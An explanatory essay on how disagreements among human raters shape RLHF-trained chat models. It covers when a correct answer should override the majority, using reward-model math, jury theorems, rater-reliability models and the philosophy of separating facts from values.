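# Factual and value disagreement among AI raters: when one correct answer should prevail

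## How do raters' disagreements reach an AI model?

Companies that build AI chat models train them partly on human ratings. A rater, whom many papers call an annotator, is a person who labels a model's answers or compares them, usually for pay. Raters often disagree. They may want different things from an answer, or rank honesty and kindness differently when the two conflict, or one of them may be wrong. Training procedures mostly treat these cases alike, pooling the ratings and training the model on the result. Pooling may be a fair compromise when raters differ in taste or values, but when most of them have made the same mistake, the model learns it. A developer therefore has to decide when to follow the ratings and when one correct answer should prevail against them, and that decision depends on how ratings affect a model.

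### From a rating to a trained model

The standard procedure for training a model on raters' judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes three steps. First, developers take a language model that only predicts how a text continues and train it on examples of questions with good answers, until it answers questions. Second, raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, sometimes marking whether it is much better or only slightly better. Developers use these records, called preference data, to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a question with an answer and returns a single number, the score. Third, the first model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring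 answers more likely. Raters never see most of these answers, and their judgments reach the final model only through the score.

RLHF is now one stage in a longer training process. Developers also reward models for answers that a program can check, such as the result of a calculation, without relying on raters' opinions. Preference data matters most for tasks where no such program is available.

A formula called the Bradley–Terry model connects choices with scores. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then

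P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The reward model's predicted probability that a rater will choose one response over another depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. For the higher-scoring response, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The penalty for each recorded choice is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. Training reduces the average penalty.

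Suppose ten raters compare two answers to the question whether antibiotics cure a cold. Answer A is a friendly, confident recommendation to start a course early. Answer B is a drier explanation that viruses cause colds and that antibiotics do not act on viruses. Six raters choose A and four choose B. The average penalty on this pair is

−0.6 log P − 0.4 log(1 − P)

and it is smallest at P = 0.6. Solving the formula for the gap gives r_A − r_B = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405. So the false answer ends up 0.405 points ahead. A split of nine to one would put it 2.197 points ahead, and an even split would leave the two level.

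The last step of training can greatly magnify A's lead among the raters. An algorithm that only maximised the score would push the model towards A every time, however small A's lead. In practice, developers add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The best trade-off between score and penalty then multiplies the starting odds of A against B by e^(gap/β), where the gap is A's lead in score and β is the weight of the penalty. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, then with β = 1 the trained model gives A 60% of the time, the same share as among the raters. With β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, and the model gives A about 98% of the time.

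Many teams take a majority vote before training, which reduces six votes for A and four for B to a single vote for A. For that pair alone, the penalty −log P, where P is the model's predicted probability that A is preferred, keeps falling as A's score rises further above B's. Training therefore pushes the scores apart until other pairs counteract it or the run ends.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how reward models behave on contested pairs. They trained one on majority votes and tested it on 500 new pairs. It gave its favoured answer an average probability of winning of 0.786 where raters had agreed and 0.798 where they had clearly split. Training on every individual vote lowered these figures to 0.669 and 0.663, so the model's predictions became less confident on both kinds of pair but still did not distinguish between them. The result in the ten-rater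 example requires many votes on the same pair. A real reward model is trained on only a handful of votes per pair and has to generalise from features such as length and tone.

Zhang and colleagues had more success with reward models that predict a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, these models scored 0.615 at detecting contested pairs in one dataset, compared with 0.458 for single-score models. A model that predicts a spread can flag that raters will probably disagree, but it can't identify why.

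### Facts, values and label variation

The reasons matter because very different situations can produce the same 0.405. The antibiotics case is a factual disagreement, meaning one about what is, was or will be the case. Six raters hold a false belief about colds and four do not.

A value disagreement concerns what is good, right, fair or worth its drawbacks, and it can persist even when everyone accepts the same facts. Suppose a user asks whether to take a better-paid job far from their ageing mother. Two raters might agree about the salary, the distance and the mother's health but prefer different advice because one of them puts family duty first.

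Label variation is a wider term for differences between raters' labels that have valid reasons behind them. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) contrasts it with annotation error, where the reason for a label is invalid because the rater was careless, misread the instructions or struggled with a faulty interface. In one of the datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer is 356 words long and the other is 53. A rater who wants the considerations laid out and a rater who wants a short recommendation both have good reasons for their choice. Value disagreements, differences of taste and questions that allow two readings all produce label variation. The labels from the six raters who chose antibiotics don't count as label variation, however sincere the raters were.

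*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) arranges tasks on a scale by how much valid variation to expect in raters' answers. At one end is counting how often the name Susan occurs in a document, where any departure from the true count is noise. At the other end is identifying sexist language, where people draw on their own experience and the spread of their answers is the information. Some noise remains even there, they add, because people still get tired and misread things. A preference between two chat answers can fall anywhere on this scale, and often falls at several points at once. The antibiotics answers, for example, differ in both truth and warmth.

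### How often raters disagree, and over what

Most public preference datasets cannot show how much raters disagree, because they record only one rating or a combined label for each item. Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual ratings for two datasets that had several raters per item. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, with four raters comparing each pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five raters scoring each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless every rater had at most a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverge.

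They then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format (lists, headings, paragraphs) | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
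| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because a disagreement can have several causes. Length plays a part in roughly two out of five disagreements. Xu and colleagues conclude from the last row that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of the disagreements.

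That conclusion is probably right about carelessness, but the row counts disagreements over answers that contain mistakes, which is slightly different. In one example, a user asks for an efficient way to find a generator of a certain mathematical group. One answer suggests Pollard's rho algorithm and the other the sieve of Eratosthenes, and neither solves the problem. The table combines two sources of disagreement over such errors. Some raters miss the error, which is a failure of knowledge. Others notice it but mind it less than their colleagues do, which is closer to a difference in values.

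There are other reasons not to read 14% or 24% as the general share of factual mistakes. The categories come from a sample of 100 diverging pairs per dataset, with 50 more to test whether the researchers sorted them consistently, so the percentages are rough. The requests were about ordinary topics such as recipes, necklaces and computer code, and questions about contested medicine or history might give quite different results. Counting disagreements also misses every error that all the raters share. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, make the general point that raters can agree with one another while applying the same flawed assumption.

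Some ratings express little or no opinion. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chat models should use what they remember about a user, ten raters repeated their own comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 cases, where chance would have given about half. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, connect such results with a long tradition of survey research, which found that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion. When they removed the least consistent raters from data on how harmful various prompts were, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of the prompts. So part of the apparent disagreement between raters may arise because individual raters have no settled view, and neither a theory of facts nor a theory of values will help much with that part.

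### What it can mean to override raters

Developers override raters when they train or grade a model by an answer judged correct even though some or most raters prefer another. They can do this in several ways, which have different effects in the antibiotics example.

The most direct fix is to relabel the item. A specialist or a tie-breaking rater records B as the winner, and training then pushes B's score above A's. The developer needs to know which items to correct, and someone needs the authority to correct them.

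Developers can drop items on which raters disagree. NVIDIA left pairs with high disagreement out of its original release of HelpSteer2. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a more selective filter, which removes logically inconsistent labels but keeps cases where two raters agree on the better answer and one rates the other answer normal while the second rates it bad. Dropping an item doesn't replace the raters' choice with the correct answer. The reward model learns nothing from that pair and scores its two answers based on what it learned from other pairs. If raters preferred friendly, confident answers in those pairs, the model may still give a higher score to a wrong answer written that way.

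A third option is to weight the raters. If the four who chose B count double, the split becomes six to eight and the gap becomes ln(6/8) ≈ −0.288, so B leads. The weights might come from a knowledge test, a statistical model of each rater's reliability, or each rater's consistency over time. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding or downweighting answers that show no stable preference.

Developers can also choose different raters from the start, which can change the labels. MultiPref had two ordinary crowdworkers and two raters screened as experts on every pair. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked at the 2,885 pairs on which each group was unanimous. The experts' label differed from the crowd's on 23.6% of them, and on 9.2% the two groups picked opposite winners. Jha regards the 9.2% as a minimum, because unanimous pairs are the easier ones. The experts also often disagreed with each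 other, on 50.1% of pairs over the whole dataset. They were screened partly by university degree, which does not settle questions such as how long an answer should be. Replacing people with a language model as judge is not neutral either. Jha tested three such judges, and all of them agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

Finally, a developer can train a model on a written rule. In Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. Kraus and Kroll say the method does not use directly gathered human preferences. A rule against recommending antibiotics for viral infections would decide the example without a vote. But a rule can be flawed even when raters apply it consistently. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers whose strict definition of television violence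 led to very good agreement among raters, but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

All these methods risk erasing legitimate views. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined. A developer who relabels every "1963" as a mistake removes a date that makes sense to people in Sabah, without correcting any error. Chua and colleagues also asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject three answers to each of 107 prompts, with three people judging each prompt. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers won majority acceptance, and a system that keeps a single winner would discard all but one. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because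 participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would produce about 80%. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, since some reflect coherent local or practical points of view.

The opposite risk is teaching the model falsehoods. If a developer declines to override the raters out of respect for them, the model will recommend antibiotics for colds nearly every time. Treating the split as a difference of perspective would be little better, since the model might then present the matter as open, a fault known as false balance. The Malaysian question and the antibiotics question can produce the same six-to-four split in the preference data. Yet both answers to the Malaysian question are defensible, depending on what "independence" refers to, while no reading of the antibiotics question makes answer A true.

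## Why not simply follow the majority of raters?

The reason to count votes depends on what the raters disagree about. The correct answer to the antibiotics question doesn't depend on the votes, which are only evidence about it and may be good or bad evidence. On the question about the better-paid job and the ageing mother, the raters' attitudes are a large part of what the developer wants to know.

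### Beliefs multiplied by values

Decision theorists usually measure the worth of an option by its expected value. They list the ways things could turn out, multiply the probability of each by the value of what would then happen, and add up the results:

expected value of an option = Σ P(state) × V(outcome in that state)

P stands for a person's beliefs and V for their values. People can differ in either.

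Suppose a coastal town asks a chat model whether to build a flood barrier, and three raters compare an answer in favour with an answer against. The barrier costs 20 units. A flood would do 100 units of damage without it and none with it. Ana puts the chance of a flood during the barrier's lifetime at 30%. Ben has the same values as Ana but puts the chance at 10%. Chloe accepts Ana's 30% but also counts the sea view that the barrier would block as a loss of 15 units.

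| Rater | Chance of a flood | Expected loss without barrier | Loss with barrier | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30% | 30 | 20 | barrier |
| Ben | 10% | 10 | 20 | no barrier |
| Chloe | 30% | 30 | 35 | no barrier |

The vote is two to one against the barrier. Then someone finds reliable tide records that put the chance at 30%. Ben changes sides and the vote becomes two to one in favour, although nobody's values have changed. Chloe had accepted the 30% all along and still prefers no barrier, so she and Ana disagree even though they agree on the facts.

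Ana and Ben want a barrier if the chance is above 20%, and Chloe wants one only if it is above 35%, so their different values change the vote only when the agreed chance lies between those figures. If the records had shown 10%, all three would have rejected the barrier. Some claims, such as "the town is safe", combine belief and value in a way that is harder to separate.

Preference data would contain the three votes but not the numbers behind them. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rater comparing a short route along a cliff edge with a longer route inland. If she expects the trained car to drive perfectly, she prefers the cliff road. If the car drives less well than she expected and goes over the edge, her preference will have contributed to the crash, even though she wanted a safe arrival as much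 as anyone. In an experiment, Dandekar and colleagues changed human raters' preferences by changing their beliefs about the agent's abilities. The usual training formulas have no separate term for such beliefs, so a false belief about the car is scored as if the rater simply liked cliff roads.

### When a majority finds the truth

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for trusting a majority. Suppose that one of two answers is correct, that each voter picks the correct one with the same probability p, and that voters err independently. If p is above one half, the probability that the majority is correct rises towards 1 as the group grows (keeping its size odd to avoid ties). If p is below one half, that probability falls towards 0.

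With 11 raters, at least six must be right:

P(majority is right) = Σ (from k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(11 − k)

Here C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of 11. For p = 0.6, the chance that exactly six are right is 462 × 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁵, or about 22.1%, and the whole sum is 75.3%, compared with 60% for a single rater. For p = 0.4, the sum is 24.7%, so the majority does worse than a single rater, who is right 40% of the time. With 101 raters, the two sums become about 98% and 2%.

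The theorem doesn't apply to whether gold or silver makes the better gift, because it assumes that one option is objectively correct. *Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, calls this the main metaphysical assumption behind all such results. Even on factual questions, p depends on the question as much as on the rater. Someone who is right 95% of the time about arithmetic may be right 40% of the time about antibiotics. A developer can't tell from the votes alone whether p is above or below 0.5, because a six-to-four split for A is exactly as likely when A is true and p is 0.6 as when B is true and p is 0.4.

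Independence is the condition more likely to fail. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* argues that in many expert panels, and arguably in all courtrooms, jurors' votes depend on the truth only through a shared body of evidence. Raters who have read the same websites are in that position. Suppose the websites are sound on 80% of medical questions and misleading on the other 20%. Each rater answers correctly 70% of the time on the first group and 20% of the time on the second, so the average rater is still right 60% of the time. Eleven raters produce a correct majority on about 74% of questions, only slightly fewer than independent raters would. But 101 raters reach only 80%, compared with 98% for independent raters. Adding more raters can't raise the figure above 80%, because it makes a wrong majority almost certain on the questions where the websites mislead.

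### Estimating which raters are reliable

Giving reliable raters more weight requires knowing which raters are reliable, and usually there is no answer key to check them against. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate error rates without one, for patient records where the "true" response is often unavailable.

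Their model assumes that each item has one true answer, which nobody observes. It also gives each rater a table that lists, for every possible true answer, the probability that the rater will give each label. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) call this table an error matrix in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*. For example, a rater might miss a third of false claims but almost never reject a true one.

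1. Make a first guess at the true answer to every item, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct. Count how often each rater gives each label for each true answer, and how common each true answer is.
3. For each item and each possible answer, multiply how common that answer is by the probability that each rater would give the label they gave if it were true. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
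4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities in place of the guesses, and go on until the figures stop changing.

Suppose step 2 estimates Dora's accuracy at 90% and Emil's and Farah's at 60%, with true and false claims equally common. Dora labels a claim false and the others label it true. The product for "true" is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018, and for "false" it is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072. After rescaling, the claim has an 80% probability of being false, even though two of the three raters labeled it true.

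Majority voting can work well. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared it with Dawid–Skene on simulated raters, with three labels per item. In a pool of five experts and seven mediocre raters, majority voting recovered the right label for 85.4% of items and Dawid–Skene for 88.7%. The gap was wider in a different pool, where raters missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms. There, majority voting recovered 79.4% and Dawid–Skene 88.1%, because a vote count can't correct for errors that mostly go in one direction.

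The weak point is the estimate of Dora's accuracy as 90%. Without an answer key, that estimate can only reflect how well her labels fit the pattern in everyone's labels. According to *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), this is enough if there are at least three informative raters and their labels are independent of one another once the true answer is fixed. But the model would fit the labels equally well if one swapped "true" and "false" in all the inferred answers, which would turn every 90% accuracy into 10%. Analysts choose between the two solutions by assuming that raters are mostly right. The software that Pullin and colleagues wrote, for example, starts from a weak presumption of 60% accuracy. When most raters believe the same medical myths, this assumption fails on the questions that matter, and the algorithm will tend to underestimate the accuracy of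 the few who know better.

Copying causes a similar problem. Suppose Dora is right 70% of the time and Emil and Farah are each right 65% of the time, but Farah always copies Emil. If Emil and Farah label a claim true and Dora labels it false, a calculation that assumes independence gives "true" a probability of about 60%. Counting the copied label only once gives "false" a probability of about 56%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) works through a comparable case with three AI judges, two of which share much of their training data. Assuming independence leads to the wrong choice in that case, even when the calculation uses each judge's exact accuracy.

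Allowing for hard questions doesn't help much either. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, in which the probability of a correct label is 1 / (1 + e^−αβ), where α is the rater's ability and β is how easy the item is. If two raters both have positive ability, their probabilities of labeling a given item correctly are either both above one half or both below it. The formula therefore can't represent a question that most competent people get wrong and a few specialists get right.

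### A truth that only a minority knows

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed a method for questions of that kind in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. They ask each person to answer the question and to predict how others will answer. Then they choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call the surprisingly popular answer.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because Philadelphia is large and historic, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who answer yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who know about Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered. Both groups therefore predict a high share of yes votes. The actual share is lower, so "no" is surprisingly popular.

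Prelec and colleagues show that asking people how confident they are isn't enough. They compare the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) with the question of whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). They model both questions with ideally rational respondents, who know how the votes would split if each answer were true but don't know which answer is true.

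| In the model | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who answer no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes share | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | no | yes |

The two columns have identical votes and confidence but opposite correct answers, so no formula that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. The predictions differ between the columns, so they can be used to tell the two cases apart.

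Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals and 14% for general knowledge. The art questions show how a majority vote can be less accurate than the average voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted this shared knowledge once for every person.

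For the antibiotics question, a developer would have to ask raters directly whether antibiotics cure colds, because a choice between two chat answers also depends on the answers' tone. Suppose six of ten raters say yes and expect 90% to agree, while the other four say no and expect 70% to say yes. On average, the raters predict that 82% will say yes, but only 60% do, so "no" wins because it is more popular than they predicted.

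The surprisingly popular method is guaranteed only to give the best answer based on the respondents' combined evidence, and if that evidence is misleading, the answer will be too. It also relies on people having a fair idea of how others would vote in each case. If 8% of raters believe the Moon landings were staged, for example, but raters on average predict that 3% do, "staged" is the surprisingly popular answer. A developer who overrode a large majority on this basis alone would be taking a considerable risk.

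The method loses its meaning when applied to tastes. If more people prefer silver necklaces than anyone predicted, that doesn't make silver the correct preference. Dawid–Skene has the same limit, since Pullin and colleagues say it estimates an item's true class "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined". Where there is no single answer, keeping the whole spread of labels makes more sense. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) did this with a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence in each pair followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The uncertainty of a model trained on the full spread correlated with the raters' disagreement at 0.643, compared with 0.487 for a model trained on majority labels. Getting most of that benefit required 20 to 50 raters per item, far more than MultiPref or HelpSteer2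 used.

### Agreement for conflicting reasons

A choice that depends on both beliefs and values can be wrong even when everyone agrees on it. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel to the death. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and his own death at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. At 85%, the expected value of fighting is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10, so both prefer the duel.

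A man with these values will want to duel only if he is more than five-sixths sure of winning. Two people can't both have that chance of winning the same duel, so at least one of them is badly wrong. Both want to fight because their opposed wishes and incompatible beliefs cancel out. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. Gilboa and colleagues claim that such agreement gives society no reason to endorse the duel, though they don't conclude that someone should stop it.

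Sensible people can agree on a choice for very different reasons. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) describes a poor, traditional country that could have a bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Some of its people expect the bridge to sweep away the old way of life, and welcome that. The rest love the old way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience while leaving it intact. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks an international organisation should not cite that agreement as its reason to pay for it. Ben and Chloe are a mild case. Both voted against the flood barrier, Ben because of a mistaken estimate and Chloe because of the view, but the preference data would contain two matching votes.

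### What Hylland and Zeckhauser proved

One natural remedy is to pool beliefs and values separately and let the group choose from the results. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, asked what such a procedure could achieve. They assumed that individuals and the group alike choose by maximising expected value, and required four things of the procedure:

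1. The group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities.
2. The group's values depend only on the members' values.
3. The pooling of beliefs respects unanimity, so that when all members hold the same beliefs, the group holds them too.
4. The whole procedure guarantees Pareto optimality, so that the group never picks an option when another is available that every member prefers.

They proved that only a dictatorial way of pooling beliefs meets all four, meaning that the group's probabilities are always those of one particular member, whatever the others think.

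The duel shows how the conditions conflict. Suppose society averages the two men's beliefs and their values. Each man then has a 50% chance of winning, and either result has an average value of (1 − 5) / 2 = −2. No duel is worth 0, so society prefers no duel, although both men prefer to fight. Averaging satisfies the first three conditions but violates the fourth. Other weights might satisfy all four in this case, but the theorem implies that any rule short of dictatorship will fail in some case. Using only one man's beliefs while still averaging the values wouldn't help here, because the duel is worth −2 whoever wins.

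A developer can still pool raters' estimates of the flood risk in one step and their feelings about the view in another, but the theorem shows that the result can go against a unanimous preference. The developer should therefore expect the model to occasionally give an answer that every rater liked less than the alternative. Such an answer doesn't by itself show that the procedure is faulty.

Most later writers drop or weaken the fourth condition, Pareto. According to Mongin, they usually argue that a group has to be rational, so it can't also satisfy Pareto. His own argument is that somebody who ranks options on behalf of others needs reasons for the ranking. A bare preference is not a reason, so the reasons have to come from the individuals, and in cases like the bridge those reasons conflict. This argument doesn't require holding the group to the same theory of rationality as its members.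 Other writers keep Pareto and drop the requirement that the group maximise expected value. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* also lets the value of an outcome depend on the state of the world in which it occurs, but a weaker form of the impossibility still follows under stronger assumptions.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler keep a restricted version of Pareto. Society has to follow unanimous indifference between two options only where everyone agrees on the probabilities involved. They prove that this holds exactly when society's probabilities are a weighted sum of the individuals' probabilities and its values are a weighted sum of their values. So the separate pooling that failed the original test passes the restricted one. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, suggest another test because beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong. A unanimous preference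 counts only if some belief would justify it for everyone if they all held it. The duel fails because no shared belief could make both men want to fight. Ben's and Chloe's votes pass because both would reject the barrier if they thought the chance of a flood was 10%. But the tide records show a 30% chance, so votes can pass this test and still rest on a mistake.

Beliefs can also be pooled in ways other than weighted averaging. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) also requires the group to revise its beliefs correctly as evidence comes in. Values then still combine by weighted sums, but beliefs combine geometrically. To do this, one raises each person's probabilities to the power of that person's weight, multiplies them across people, and rescales the results so they sum to 1. If two people of equal weight put the chance of a flood at 90% and 50%, the ordinary average is 70% and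 the geometric one is 75%.

Even full agreement on a belief can mislead. Mongin describes an urn in which, say, one ball in ten is white and the rest are black. Two players each draw a ball in private and put it back. Asked whether the total number of white balls drawn is even, both answer that this is unlikely. A player who drew black would have thought an even total likely, because the other player had probably drawn black too, so both must have drawn white. An observer who hears both answers should therefore conclude that the total is two, an even number, although both players called that unlikely. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that the restricted Pareto condition has the same problem, which it calls "complementary ignorance".

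If the players hear each other's answers, each works out what the other drew and corrects their own answer. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) recommend something similar for committees that oversee an AI system. They would first help members resolve disagreements of belief by sharing information and checking sources, and only then look for a plan that suits people whose beliefs or values still differ. They also warn that too much pressure to agree produces groupthink. Raters who discuss a question before voting may pool their evidence, but they give up the independence that Condorcet's result relies on.

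## Can facts and values be separated within one judgment?

Pooling beliefs and values separately works only if each rater's judgment can be separated into the two. This was possible for the votes on the flood barrier because Ana, Ben and Chloe could each estimate the chance of a flood and put numbers on what they stood to lose. A rater who approves the answer "the town is safe" gives no such numbers. Some philosophers doubt that anyone could give them for many everyday judgments, while others think careful wording is enough to separate the two.

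### Words that describe and judge at once

Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that facts and values cannot be separated in judgments that use words such as "cruel". A historian can write that a king was exceptionally cruel and that his cruelty provoked a rebellion, and readers will take both as statements of fact. But someone who calls a teacher cruel has criticised the teacher without needing to add that cruelty is bad. Philosophers, following Bernard Williams, call such words thick. Thin words such as "good" and "right" evaluate without describing much.

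Putnam argued that "cruel" can't be split into a description, "causes great suffering", and a verdict, "and that is bad", because the description doesn't pick out the right cases. Surgeons who operated before anaesthesia caused terrible pain, but most weren't cruel, and people can be very cruel without causing any obvious pain. To know what counts as cruel, a person has to understand why people condemn it.

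Putnam's argument is about the word "cruel", though. Two raters who disagree about whether a father in a story is cruel can drop the word and ask what he did, how often, and what he knew about the effects. Those questions have answers even if the descriptive part of the word's meaning can't be separated from the evaluative part.

Judgments that something is "safe" can be separated more easily into facts and values. William Lowrance, in *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), defined a thing as safe if people judge its risks acceptable. Risk in his sense combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Researchers can estimate both, but they can't measure how much risk people ought to accept. Arguments over vaccine "safety" or the word "genocide" raise similar difficulties.

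In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova calls such statements mixed claims. A mixed claim is an empirical claim about a cause or correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgment. One of her examples is that long commutes correlate with lower well-being. Psychologists measure well-being as a balance of pleasant over unpleasant emotions, as satisfaction with one's life, or as good functioning, and choosing among these measures requires a judgment about what makes a life go well. The choice can change the finding. Alexandrova cites a 2010 article in which Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Two raters could both know this result and still disagree about whether a high income makes people better off.

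### How much evidence is enough

Values can also enter a claim whose words are purely descriptive. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, pointed out that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide whether the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

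Expected value makes the point exact. Let p be the probability that the hypothesis is true, a the cost of accepting it if it is false, and b the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a and rejecting has an expected cost of p × b, so accepting is better when

p > a / (a + b)

If wrongly accepting the buckles is four times as bad as wrongly rejecting them, the threshold for accepting them is 80%, and if the ratio for the drug is 999 to 1, its threshold is 99.9%. When the evidence makes each hypothesis 95% likely, one should therefore accept the buckles and reject the drug. Likewise, two raters who agree that the drug is 95% likely to be harmless can disagree about whether an answer should state flatly that it is.

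Inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) argues that scientists run this risk long before they reach a conclusion. Her main case resembles data labelling. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a cancer study of rats given dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists evaluated the same slides of female rats' livers for that study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and the tumour counts differed. The seven pathologists on the 1990 panel had new diagnostic standards but still couldn't readily agree, so they took a majority vote. The state of Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after their count.

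A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers, and regulators may allow too much dioxin as a result. Calling them all malignant will raise false alarms, and industry may pay for needless controls. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would usually keep these consequences from influencing the diagnosis, but it couldn't in this case because the livers from the two higher doses showed visible signs of poisoning. Douglas concludes that the pathologists had to consider which mistake would be worse. Instructing AI raters to mark every doubtful medical claim as false makes the same kind of choice for them.

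Douglas limits the role of values to helping people decide which error to risk when the evidence leaves room for doubt. Values are never evidence themselves, so a pathologist who sees no tumour because she hopes there isn't one has reasoned badly, whatever her values.

### Reporting probabilities and hedging claims

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew a different conclusion from Rudner's argument. If accepting a hypothesis means weighing consequences, he argued, scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them, and leave the weighing to whoever has to act. Jeffrey imagines a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. The probability might be high enough to inoculate pet monkeys but too low to inoculate children, and the scientist can't tell from the hypothesis who will receive the vaccine.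 His proposal suits chat models well, since one model serves many users with different things at stake.

Rudner anticipated this reply, objecting that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, so the same problem arises. This seems weak, because a person can be 95% confident of something without first accepting a theory about their own confidence. The rat livers are a more serious problem for Jeffrey, because any probability that dioxin causes cancer at a given dose depends on tumour counts that already reflect the pathologists' decisions about borderline growths. Someone who receives only the final probability can't undo those decisions. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.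 Advisers have to put their results in a form that others can use, which Steele argues requires value judgments.

The philosopher Gregor Betz proposed that scientists weaken their claims until nobody could reasonably doubt them, for instance by giving a range or by saying only that an effect is possible. If a claim is certain enough for every practical purpose, nobody needs to consider how bad it would be if the claim were wrong.

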